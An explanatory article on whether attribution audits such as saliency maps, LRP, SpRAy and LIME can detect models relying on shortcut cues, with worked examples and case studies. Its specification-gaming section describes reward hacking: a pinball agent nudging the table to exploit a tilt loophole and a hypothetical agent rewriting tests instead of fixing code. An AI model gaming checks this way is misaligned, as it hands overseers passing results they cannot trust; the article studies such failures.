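# Can attribution audits reliably catch models that exploit proxies instead of the intended signal?

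## How models learn shortcuts and how attribution maps work

A machine-learning model trained on labeled examples can perform well on them for reasons its makers never intended. An attribution audit is one proposed safeguard. Before release, an auditor computes how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output, then uses those scores to judge whether the model relies on the right evidence.

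*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the image, and the engineer does not know about the tag. In an example with invented numbers, two hospitals supply equal numbers of training images. Hospital A is a joint clinic where 80 percent of patients have arthritis, and its scanner prints a small tag in the corner of every image. Hospital B prints no tag, and 20 percent of its patients have arthritis. A model that answers "arthritis" when the tag is present and "healthy" otherwise is right 80 percent of the time without using the knee.

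The intended signal is the evidence the designers want the model to use, which here is the visible damage in the joint (the lesion). The tag is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not the intended signal. Many papers call this a spurious cue. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real use.

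The data alone can't show which cues are shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ as spuriously correlated when $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$. The tag meets this definition, since arthritis has a probability of 0.8 given the tag and 0.5 overall, but so does the lesion. Only someone who knows about knees can say which of the two is illegitimate, and Adebayo and colleagues accept that this judgment ultimately needs domain expertise. *UNMASK* also separates the correlations in the data from the smaller set that the trained model exploits, which is the set an audit is about. The tag can predict arthritis in the archive even if a particular model doesn't use it.

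A leaked cue is a shortcut that helps predict the answer in the training data but will be missing or useless when the model is deployed. Suppose surgeons draw a planning line on the X-ray after diagnosing arthritis, and the archive keeps the marked copy. The line predicts the label almost perfectly, but new patients' images won't have one. The hospital tag is also a leaked cue if the model is sold to a third hospital where the tag never appears.

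A label proxy is a training target that stands in for what the designers care about, so the fault lies in the target instead of the input. If the archive records who had knee surgery, and the developers use surgery as the label for arthritis, the model learns to predict surgery, which also depends on who could afford it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon with this problem. It was trained on past human decisions as a stand-in for the strength of the candidates, and it favored men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

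### Why training accepts the shortcut

Standard training chooses the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ labeled examples:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ compares the output with the label. It does not depend on which part of $x_i$ produced the output, so a model that uses the tag and a model that uses the joint have the same loss if they give the same answers. Geirhos and colleagues write that this kind of learning picks any feature sufficient to separate the classes. In extreme cases, the learned rule depends on a single predictive pixel.

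The shortcut is also often easier to learn. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a "simplicity bias" in which deep networks tend to rely on simple cues, such as watermarks or background textures, when several cues predict the label. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimizers also favor simple functions. A tag of fixed shape in a fixed corner is among the simplest visual features, and adding more images from the same two hospitals would not remove the shortcut.

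Developers normally check a model on images they held back from training. If they choose those images at random from the same archive, the tag predicts arthritis as well as it did in training, so the tag-reading model scores 80 percent again. Developers can't tell from that score whether the model reads the tag or examines the joint.

Geirhos and colleagues use a toy task, telling stars from moons, to show the problem. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve both the training set and a held-out set from the same source: shape, location, and the count of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Their network had learned location, which became clear only when they moved the shapes and its performance fell to random guessing. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because its design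 makes it largely indifferent to position.

An external test does the same for the knee model. At a third hospital with no tags, where half the patients have arthritis, the model labels every patient healthy and scores 50 percent. This works only because the new source breaks the link between tag and disease, which a second joint clinic with the same brand of scanner might not do. Delzer and Bender add that when few examples in a same-source validation set contradict the shortcut, developers cannot use that set to choose the sounder of two models.

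### What the attribution scores measure

An attribution audit is a way to find the tag without waiting for outside data. An attribution method takes a model $f$ and one input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a score for each part of the input. For an image, the scores can be drawn as a heat map, called a saliency map. Five methods, with many variants, recur in this literature.

**Input gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, score each pixel by the size of a derivative, where $S_c$ is the model's score for class $c$:

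$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The gradient of the class score measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. It can miss a very important feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x,\, 0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the whole output.

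**Integrated Gradients.** Their remedy is to add up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input meant to represent the absence of any signal, to the real input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients assigns each feature a share of the change in the model's output between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$, so the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Calculating 20 to 300 gradients approximates the integral well enough. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition.

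**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide a prediction among features. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in a set $S$ are known, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

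This measures the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added to those already present, over every order in which the features could be added. The number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature, so practical versions use only a sample of them. Users also have to choose values to stand in for unknown features, usually taken from reference images.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and pass it back through the network one layer at a time. If $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$ in the next layer, the relevance $R$ of neuron $i$ is

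$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation gives each pixel a score by working back from the output and dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The pixel scores sum to the output, $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$, but Bach and colleagues point out that many different allocations satisfy this constraint, including some with no sensible interpretation.

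**Class activation maps.** Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, work with convolutional networks that average their last set of feature maps before the output. With $f_k(x,y)$ for the activation of unit $k$ at location $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for that unit's weight in class $c$,

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

Class activation mapping measures how much each location in the last convolutional layer adds to the class score, and the values in the map sum to that score. The map is coarse. For two of the networks they tested, Zhou and colleagues stretched a grid of 14 by 14 cells to the size of the image, so a small tag may fill only a cell or two.

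### A worked example

Suppose the knee model is simply

$$f = 0.2 \times \text{lesion} + 0.7 \times \text{tag}$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The tag counts for three and a half times as much as the disease. For a linear model with a fixed baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree: each score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value.

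| Input (lesion, tag) | Baseline (lesion, tag) | Lesion score | Tag score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the top row the audit works. The tag gets most of the credit, and anyone looking at the map would ask why.

Removing the tag from the image reduces the tag's score to zero, so the map shows only the lesion, even though the model depends on the tag as much as before. The methods do this by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists "missingness" among their standard axioms, meaning that a feature equal to its baseline value scores zero.

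Averaging over a reference set in which half the images carry the tag gives a baseline tag value of 0.5. Against that baseline, the absent tag scores −0.35, so the model's dependence on the tag is visible again. The score is also accurate, because this model does treat a missing tag as evidence against arthritis.

In the bottom row, the baseline is a healthy knee from Hospital A that includes the tag, so the tag scores zero even though it raises the output by 0.7. An auditor could have good reasons to choose this baseline. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that medical images need a realistic healthy version of the same patient's image as the baseline, because a blank image can coincide with the disease. In pressure recordings of the esophagus, low values can be the abnormality, and a zero baseline suppresses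 their scores. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same problem with skin cancer, where a black baseline gives a dark melanoma no importance. A realistic healthy baseline solves that problem, but if it includes the tag, the attribution map won't show the tag's effect on the output.

The plain input gradient has no baseline. Because this model is linear, the gradient for the tag is 0.7 on every image, tagged or not. In a deep network, the gradient holds only near the image in question, so slightly changing single pixels in an empty corner may do nothing even if adding a whole tag would change the answer. LRP does not avoid using a baseline, since *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes that it can be interpreted as implicitly using a baseline of zero.

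The baseline matters more when features interact. Sarpong and Commey work through $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), which here would be a model that responds only when lesion and tag occur together. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. With baseline (1, 0), the second feature, the tag, gets everything. By symmetry, baseline (0, 1) gives everything to the lesion. All three attributions are correct for their baselines, so an auditor who does not know which baseline a map used cannot tell what a blank corner means.

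For visible cues, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attributions on images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue predicts. This is sound advice for an auditor who already suspects the tag. An auditor who does not suspect it has to come across it, which is easy if half the images carry it. If only one image in a hundred does, 50 randomly chosen maps will include no tagged image about 60 percent of the time.

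### What "reliably catch" requires

An audit can miss a shortcut that a model uses, or raise a false alarm about a model that uses none. To count these errors, researchers need to know whether a model uses a shortcut, so they plant cues themselves. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested a detection method this way. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts that models had learned and raised no false alarms. For the fourth, where the planted cue was wind, its output was "a continuous sound". Whether that counts as a miss depends on whether a developer could have acted on that description.

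A reliable audit must catch most models that rely on shortcuts and wrongly flag few that don't. Suppose 50 models in 1,000 rely on a shortcut, and an audit flags 90 percent of them but also 10 percent of the rest. It flags 45 models correctly and 95 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in three is right. Developers who learn this from experience will start to ignore the audit.

The cue must also be unknown to the auditor when the audit begins. If the engineer already suspects the hospital tag, she can cover it and see whether the model's answer changes. This intervention test is direct and easy to run, and a saliency map adds little to it. Audits would be useful if they found shortcuts that nobody had thought to test for.

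Finally, an audit has to find the problem early enough to stop the release. A map that explains a failure after patients have received wrong diagnoses is useful to the next developer, but it comes too late to prevent those diagnoses. A reliable audit therefore has few misses and few false alarms, works on unknown cues, and produces its result before release. Showing that an audit meets one of these conditions may provide little evidence that it meets the others.

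### From shortcuts to specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. When the objective is a training reward, researchers call it reward hacking. Geirhos and colleagues describe, for example, a program that was meant to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost. They treat such cases as shortcut learning in another setting, and the two are alike in that the system scores well without achieving the intended aim.

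Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to examine both kinds of failure. One model, an image classifier, recognized horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. Another, a network trained to play Atari Pinball, scored higher than humans without ever using the flippers. It moved the ball onto a scoring switch four times to activate a multiplier, then nudged the table to keep the ball passing back and forth over a switch, gently enough to avoid a tilt. During training, the heat maps narrowed to a few pixels around the high-scoring switches and stopped highlighting the flippers.

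The pinball agent's actions produce the situations it meets later, whereas a classifier's answer has no influence on which image comes next. The agent's trick is therefore a sequence of moves, and no single input contains it. A more capable agent can also plan, and may be able to change its own evaluation. For example, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests could, given access, rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program.

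Auditors sometimes need to look at a model's behavior to understand its attribution maps. The horse classifier's heat map highlighted something that was irrelevant to the decision. The pinball agent's maps highlighted the scoring switches, which any good player also watches, but oddly not the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues understood this omission only after going back to the games in which those maps occurred and looking at what the agent did.

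## The case for attribution audits

The horse classifier and the pinball agent come from a group of Berlin researchers, including Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller. Since 2015, the group has argued that developers should examine what information a model uses as well as how often it is right. As with the knee model, a test score can't distinguish a model that recognizes horses from one that recognizes a tag on horse photographs.

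A developer could try to tell a model that recognizes horses from one that relies on the tags by testing many varied inputs, including horses without tags and tags without horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that this works in theory but consider it close to impossible in practice, because the number of possible variations is enormous and test sets are often small and unrepresentative. A tester also has to think of a variation before trying it. An attribution map avoids this guesswork by showing what the model used. A tester who knows what the decision should rest on can check the map against it. Even without that knowledge, a tester can notice that the maps for some inputs look unlike the rest.

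Delzer and Bender (2026) argue for attribution audits, saying that they have repeatedly uncovered non-obvious failures in models with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues, who studied chest X-ray models, argue that explainability should come before clinical deployment.

### The horse tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, each labeled with the objects in it, from a list of 20 kinds. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used LRP to compare two models on it. (Sebastian Bach later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin, so the 2015 and 2019 papers on the horse tag come from largely the same team.)

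One model was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design than a deep neural network. It measures edges and texture in small patches of the picture, summarizes how they differ from typical patches, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. It makes a separate summary for each of eight overlapping areas, including the whole picture and each quarter, so it can learn that a pattern matters in one part of the frame. The other model was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The scores below are average precision, in percent, which measures how reliably a model ranks pictures containing the object above the others.

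| Class | Fisher vector | Neural network | Highlighted in Fisher-vector maps | Highlighted in network maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | Wool texture and grass | Outline of the sheep |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | Water below the boat | The boat |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | A tag in the corner | Horse and rider |

The scores alone show which model is weaker on sheep, but on horses the two scores are nearly equal and only the maps show a difference. The Fisher-vector maps put almost all the relevance in the bottom-left corner, where a closer look revealed a small copyright tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and those photographs came from the same horse-themed website.

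When Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognized the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher-vector model had correctly rejected the original as a horse, but it classified the edited picture as one. These results are less likely to be flukes because the unedited horse photographs in the test set showed the same pattern. The Fisher-vector model found considerably more of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

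A tag that appears on one in five horse pictures can't explain a score of 80 by itself. The model also used the hurdles and other scenery of riding competitions, which were common in the remaining pictures.

The benchmark dates from 2007, and researchers used its photographs for eight years before anyone reported the tag, in December 2015. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this clear evidence that analyzing a model from its observed behavior does not work, and think the tag would probably still be unknown without methods like LRP. That is too strong, because nobody seems to have been testing for the tag, and they concede that a very attentive person could have spotted it in the photographs. Their explanation for why nobody did, that people checking pictures of horses look at the horses, is more convincing.

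### From single maps to whole datasets

Reading maps one at a time is slow, and only maps of inputs that contain the cue can reveal it. Four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a large set of maps into groups so that a person only has to examine a few examples of each. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, usually all the images of one class.
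2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. For PASCAL VOC the team used grids of 20 by 20 cells, and grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and apply spectral clustering, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Use gaps in a list of numbers called eigenvalues to decide which classes have distinct groups, and how many.
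5. Inspect the maps and the original images in each group.

The third and fourth steps need some mathematics. Let $w_{ij} = 1$ if map $i$ is among the nearest neighbors of map $j$ or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. Let $W$ be the table of these values, and $D$ a diagonal matrix holding the number of links each map has. The matrix $L = D - W$ then satisfies, for any list of numbers $v$ with one entry per map,

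$$v^\top L\, v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If the maps fall into groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, so $L$ has exactly one zero eigenvalue per group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are close to zero instead of exactly zero, followed by a jump called the eigengap.

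Suppose, in an invented example, that three maps highlight a tag and are all linked to one another, while two maps highlight the horse and are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to two strategies. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the groups raises the second eigenvalue to about 0.08, which is still far below the next one. (For PASCAL VOC, the team used a normalized version of $L$, so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.)

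Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies in the Fisher-vector model's horse maps, where the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and fourth. The model responded to a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, or hurdles and similar scenery. When they clustered the photographs themselves instead of the maps, they found only one connected group. The tag dominates the maps of photographs that contain it, but it covers too few pixels to make the photographs look alike.

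The maps also helped with a possible false alarm. The neural network recognized horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, which might suggest that it used the hurdles too. Its maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees instead. Many of these pictures were taken from the front in mid-jump, a view in which the network recognized horses well. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that comparing scores between groups of images can wrongly suggest that a model uses a feature when that feature only appears alongside the one it does use. They did not report editing the hurdles out, so the evidence that the network ignored them comes mainly from the maps.

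The best evidence for SpRAy concerns this same network. In 2015, Bach and colleagues concluded that it relied on the objects themselves, and they listed aeroplanes among the classes for which it used the least context. A later manual inspection of maps for all 20 classes also missed the pattern that SpRAy then found. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster contained maps that highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image.

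The cause was a routine step in preparing the data. The network accepted only square images, so the developers padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this added plain blue strips above and below the picture, and the network learned to treat those strips as evidence of an aeroplane.

To check this, the team made the images square in other ways. Random noise in the padding reduced the aeroplane score the most, random plain colors reduced it less, and sky blue reduced it least. Plain padding of a suitable color also raised the aeroplane score of pictures without aeroplanes, especially when it was added above and below the picture. The team judged that the network did not depend mainly on the padding, but warned that a camera pointed at the sky might produce many false detections.

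People read the network's maps in two rounds and found no problem with a class where it partly used a shortcut, but clustering the same kind of maps exposed it. This supports systematic audits much more than casual ones. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the search from input maps to the model's inner layers.

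### The pinball agent

Supporters claim that attribution maps reveal a game-playing agent's strategy sooner than watching it play. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that a spectator would have to watch many games to be confident that the Atari Pinball agent ignores the flippers, whereas the maps make this evident from a single game.

The maps also reflected the agent's plan in some detail. At first they highlighted the ball and a pipe-shaped target at the top right of the table. Each pass of the ball through that target changed an icon at the bottom of the screen, and the maps highlighted these icons too, as though the agent were counting them. After the fourth pass, which earned an extra ball, the highlighting moved from the icons to a similar target on the left, which the agent went on to exploit. Clustering the maps from about 95 seconds of play separated these phases more clearly than clustering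 the screen images did.

It is less clear whether the maps led to the discovery. In the main text of their paper, the team start from the maps and then go back to the games. In the appendix, they first describe the nudging as something they observed, then use LRP to analyze it. A tally of the agent's button presses, excluding the one action in ten that the program picked at random, would also have shown that it wasn't choosing the flippers. No map could show that the agent was exploiting a loophole in the simulated tilt mechanism. To recognize that, someone had to know that a real pinball machine would soon have tilted and ended the turn.

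The team's other game, Breakout, shows that the choice of attribution method matters. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball bounces above the wall. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks and computed maps at 200 points during training. In the LRP maps, relevance moved first to the ball, then to the paddle, and then to the tunnel after about 40 to 50 rounds of training. Gradient maps of the same networks gave the tunnel no weight, so an auditor using only gradient maps would have missed the change in strategy.

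### What people do with an explanation

An audit also depends on whether people draw the right conclusion from what they see. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested this with an attribution method of their own called LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, grays out random sets of patches, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to those outputs by minimizing

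$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered picture, $z'$ lists which patches it keeps, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to pictures closer to the original. LIME also limits how many patches $g$ may use. The weights of $g$ are the attribution scores. For text, LIME uses words instead of patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers had introduced this flaw to see whether people would detect it.

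The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one machine learning course. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The model misclassified a picture of a wolf without snow and a picture of a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
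|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped the students name the cue. The drop in trust is harder to interpret, because there was no comparison group and no sound model for the students to judge. Answering the same question twice, with a new picture of snow patches in between, might have made them suspicious of any model. The test was also easy, because before seeing the explanations, 17 of the 27 students did not trust the model and 12 had thought of the snow.

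Another experiment in the paper is less famous but closer to a real audit, because nobody had planted the flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in the standard 20 newsgroups dataset. It scored 94.0 percent on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the classifier scored only 57.3 percent, not far above chance. Removing many of the misleading words before training lowered accuracy on the held-out messages to 88.6 percent but raised it on the web pages to 69.0 percent.

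A developer relying on the held-out score would therefore have picked the worse model. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from both models to people recruited online, 100 for each version of the experiment, and most identified the better model. These participants knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. In a follow-up, other online workers marked words that the classifier should not use. After three rounds, which took each sequence of workers just under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

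This is probably the strongest evidence that ordinary people can act on attributions. The cue was real, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same fault, and data from another source confirmed the diagnosis. It helped that the attributions were words. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with God, and the participants didn't have to interpret a colored patch on a photograph.

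### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model that has learned general-purpose representations from huge amounts of data, and add a small classifier for their own task. A shortcut in the foundation model can pass into everything built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel, Samek, Müller and colleagues (2024) extended attribution audits to foundation models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*.

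A foundation model of this kind turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$ and has no class label to explain, so they explained similarity instead. The similarity of two images is the dot product $\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle$, and their method, BiLRP, divides it among pairs of regions, one from each image:

$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big) \otimes \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

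For each number $k$ in the representation, the method computes an LRP map for both images and multiplies every score in one map by every score in the other. A high value for a pair of regions, one from each image, means that together they make the images similar in the model's representation.

They applied this to PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, which they used as the basis for a COVID-19 classifier. The X-rays came from a large hospital archive with no COVID cases and a smaller collection with both positive and negative cases. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 percent. It classified all the archive images correctly but wrongly reported COVID in 10 of the 25 negative test images (40 percent) from the smaller collection. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated COVID X-rays as similar because they shared printed text. Comparing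 accuracy between the two sources would also have revealed a problem, but that requires knowing where each image came from, which the BiLRP analysis did not use.

CLIP, the general-purpose model on which PubMedCLIP is based, also relied on text. It treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. This makes sense because CLIP learned by matching pictures from the internet with their captions, and writing in a picture often helps with that. Kauffmann and colleagues tested the finding by adding a logo to every truck picture. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent, while a model trained with labels lost only 0.6 points. Since they now knew the cue was text, they removed the internal features of CLIP that responded most to it, and accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0 percent.

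Their third case best shows the limits of pixel maps. A simple defect detector for factory products scored each photograph by its distance from photographs of defect-free products. The pixel maps looked reassuring because most of the relevance fell on the defect, with some in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then described each image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and attributed the score to those patterns as well as to pixels. Much of the background relevance came from the finest patterns, which have nothing to do with defects.

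Shrinking the photographs with a better method, which smooths away fine detail, made the detector miss 26 percent of defects instead of 4 percent. Blurring the input removed most of the problem. An auditor with only the pixel maps might well have approved this detector, because the cue was spread thinly over the whole image and the maps had no particular location to highlight.

### What the successful audits have in common

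The cues in these cases, except the fault detector's, were things a person could point to: a tag, a strip of padding, a patch of snow, a printed label, a word. Once someone had seen the right map, they could easily name the cue. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone isn't located in any one patch of the picture.

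The cues were also common in the inputs the auditors examined. A fifth of the horse photographs had tags, so a random sample of ten would include at least one tagged photograph about 89 percent of the time. A person reading attribution maps would probably have missed a cue that appeared in one picture in a thousand, and the cue might have been too rare to form a cluster in SpRAy.

In most cases, the proof came from changing the input. The researchers cut out the tag and pasted it elsewhere, replaced the padding, added logos, or tried the text classifier on new pages. They had used the maps to find the suspected cue, which is the hard part when nobody knows what to look for, but only the later tests showed how much the model depended on it. For the aeroplanes, it depended on the cue in part, which the maps alone could not have established.

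Nearly all of these cases come from people who developed the methods, and they cover only shortcuts that were found. The reports don't include how many models used a shortcut while their maps looked fine, or how many alarms were false. The aeroplane padding is the one miss that the Berlin group documented in its own earlier work, and the group found it only because it re-examined the same network with a better tool.

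## The case against relying on attribution maps

Some popular attribution methods may produce similar heat maps for different models, though auditors who rely on the maps assume otherwise. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomizing the weights of trained networks and checking whether the maps changed. If a method produces much the same map for a trained network and a randomized one, it can't help an auditor distinguish a model that relies on the hospital tag from one that relies on the knee.

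### Maps that barely depend on the model

The team ran two tests. In the model randomization test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps at each step with the originals. In the data randomization test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95 percent of them. This network has memorized its training images and does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should not look like sensible explanations.

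They used Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits or clothing. Two of the methods were variants of those described earlier. Guided Backpropagation computes the input gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM is a variant of class activation mapping that uses gradients to weight the feature maps.

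| Method | After randomizing the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated Gradients | Map looks similar, but the signs are scrambled | Signs change, but the digit is still visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |

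Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps, also failed. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to those of the failing methods. Adebayo and colleagues found part of the reason by analyzing a network with a single convolutional layer. A pixel's gradient in that network depends on which of the units around it are active, and that pattern changes wherever the image has an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random. Integrated Gradients also multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, which is another reason its maps resemble the image.

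In an X-ray, a hospital tag and bones both have sharp edges. A method that mostly traces edges would highlight both, whichever one the model used. An auditor could therefore raise a false alarm about a sound model after noticing the tag, or clear a model that relies on the tag after noticing the bones.

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) soon challenged the tests in an earlier version of this work and defended Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and Taly had helped to develop. Nearly 80 percent of a typical digit image is black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives those pixels a score of zero for every network, and the earlier analysis had also dropped the signs of the other scores. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. For example, two lists of random positive numbers correlate above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places. When Sundararajan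 and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the original and scrambled maps fell to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero.

*Sanity Checks* reports the correlation with and without the scores' signs, and confirms that the signs scramble almost at once. So Integrated Gradients scores depend on the model, but a person looking at the map may not see that. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that the way people display these scores needs more work.

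Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. A digit image contains only the digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and a correct method would then produce similar maps for both. They built tasks in which the correct maps for different networks had to differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from a random network's. They accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but conclude that a test that both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation can pass is too weak to choose between them.

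Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the scoring of the randomization test favors noisy maps. Several of them developed LRP, which does badly on the test. A common measure of similarity between two maps is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for maps with no shared structure. Pure noise gets a nearly perfect score on the test because two noise maps have nothing in common. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

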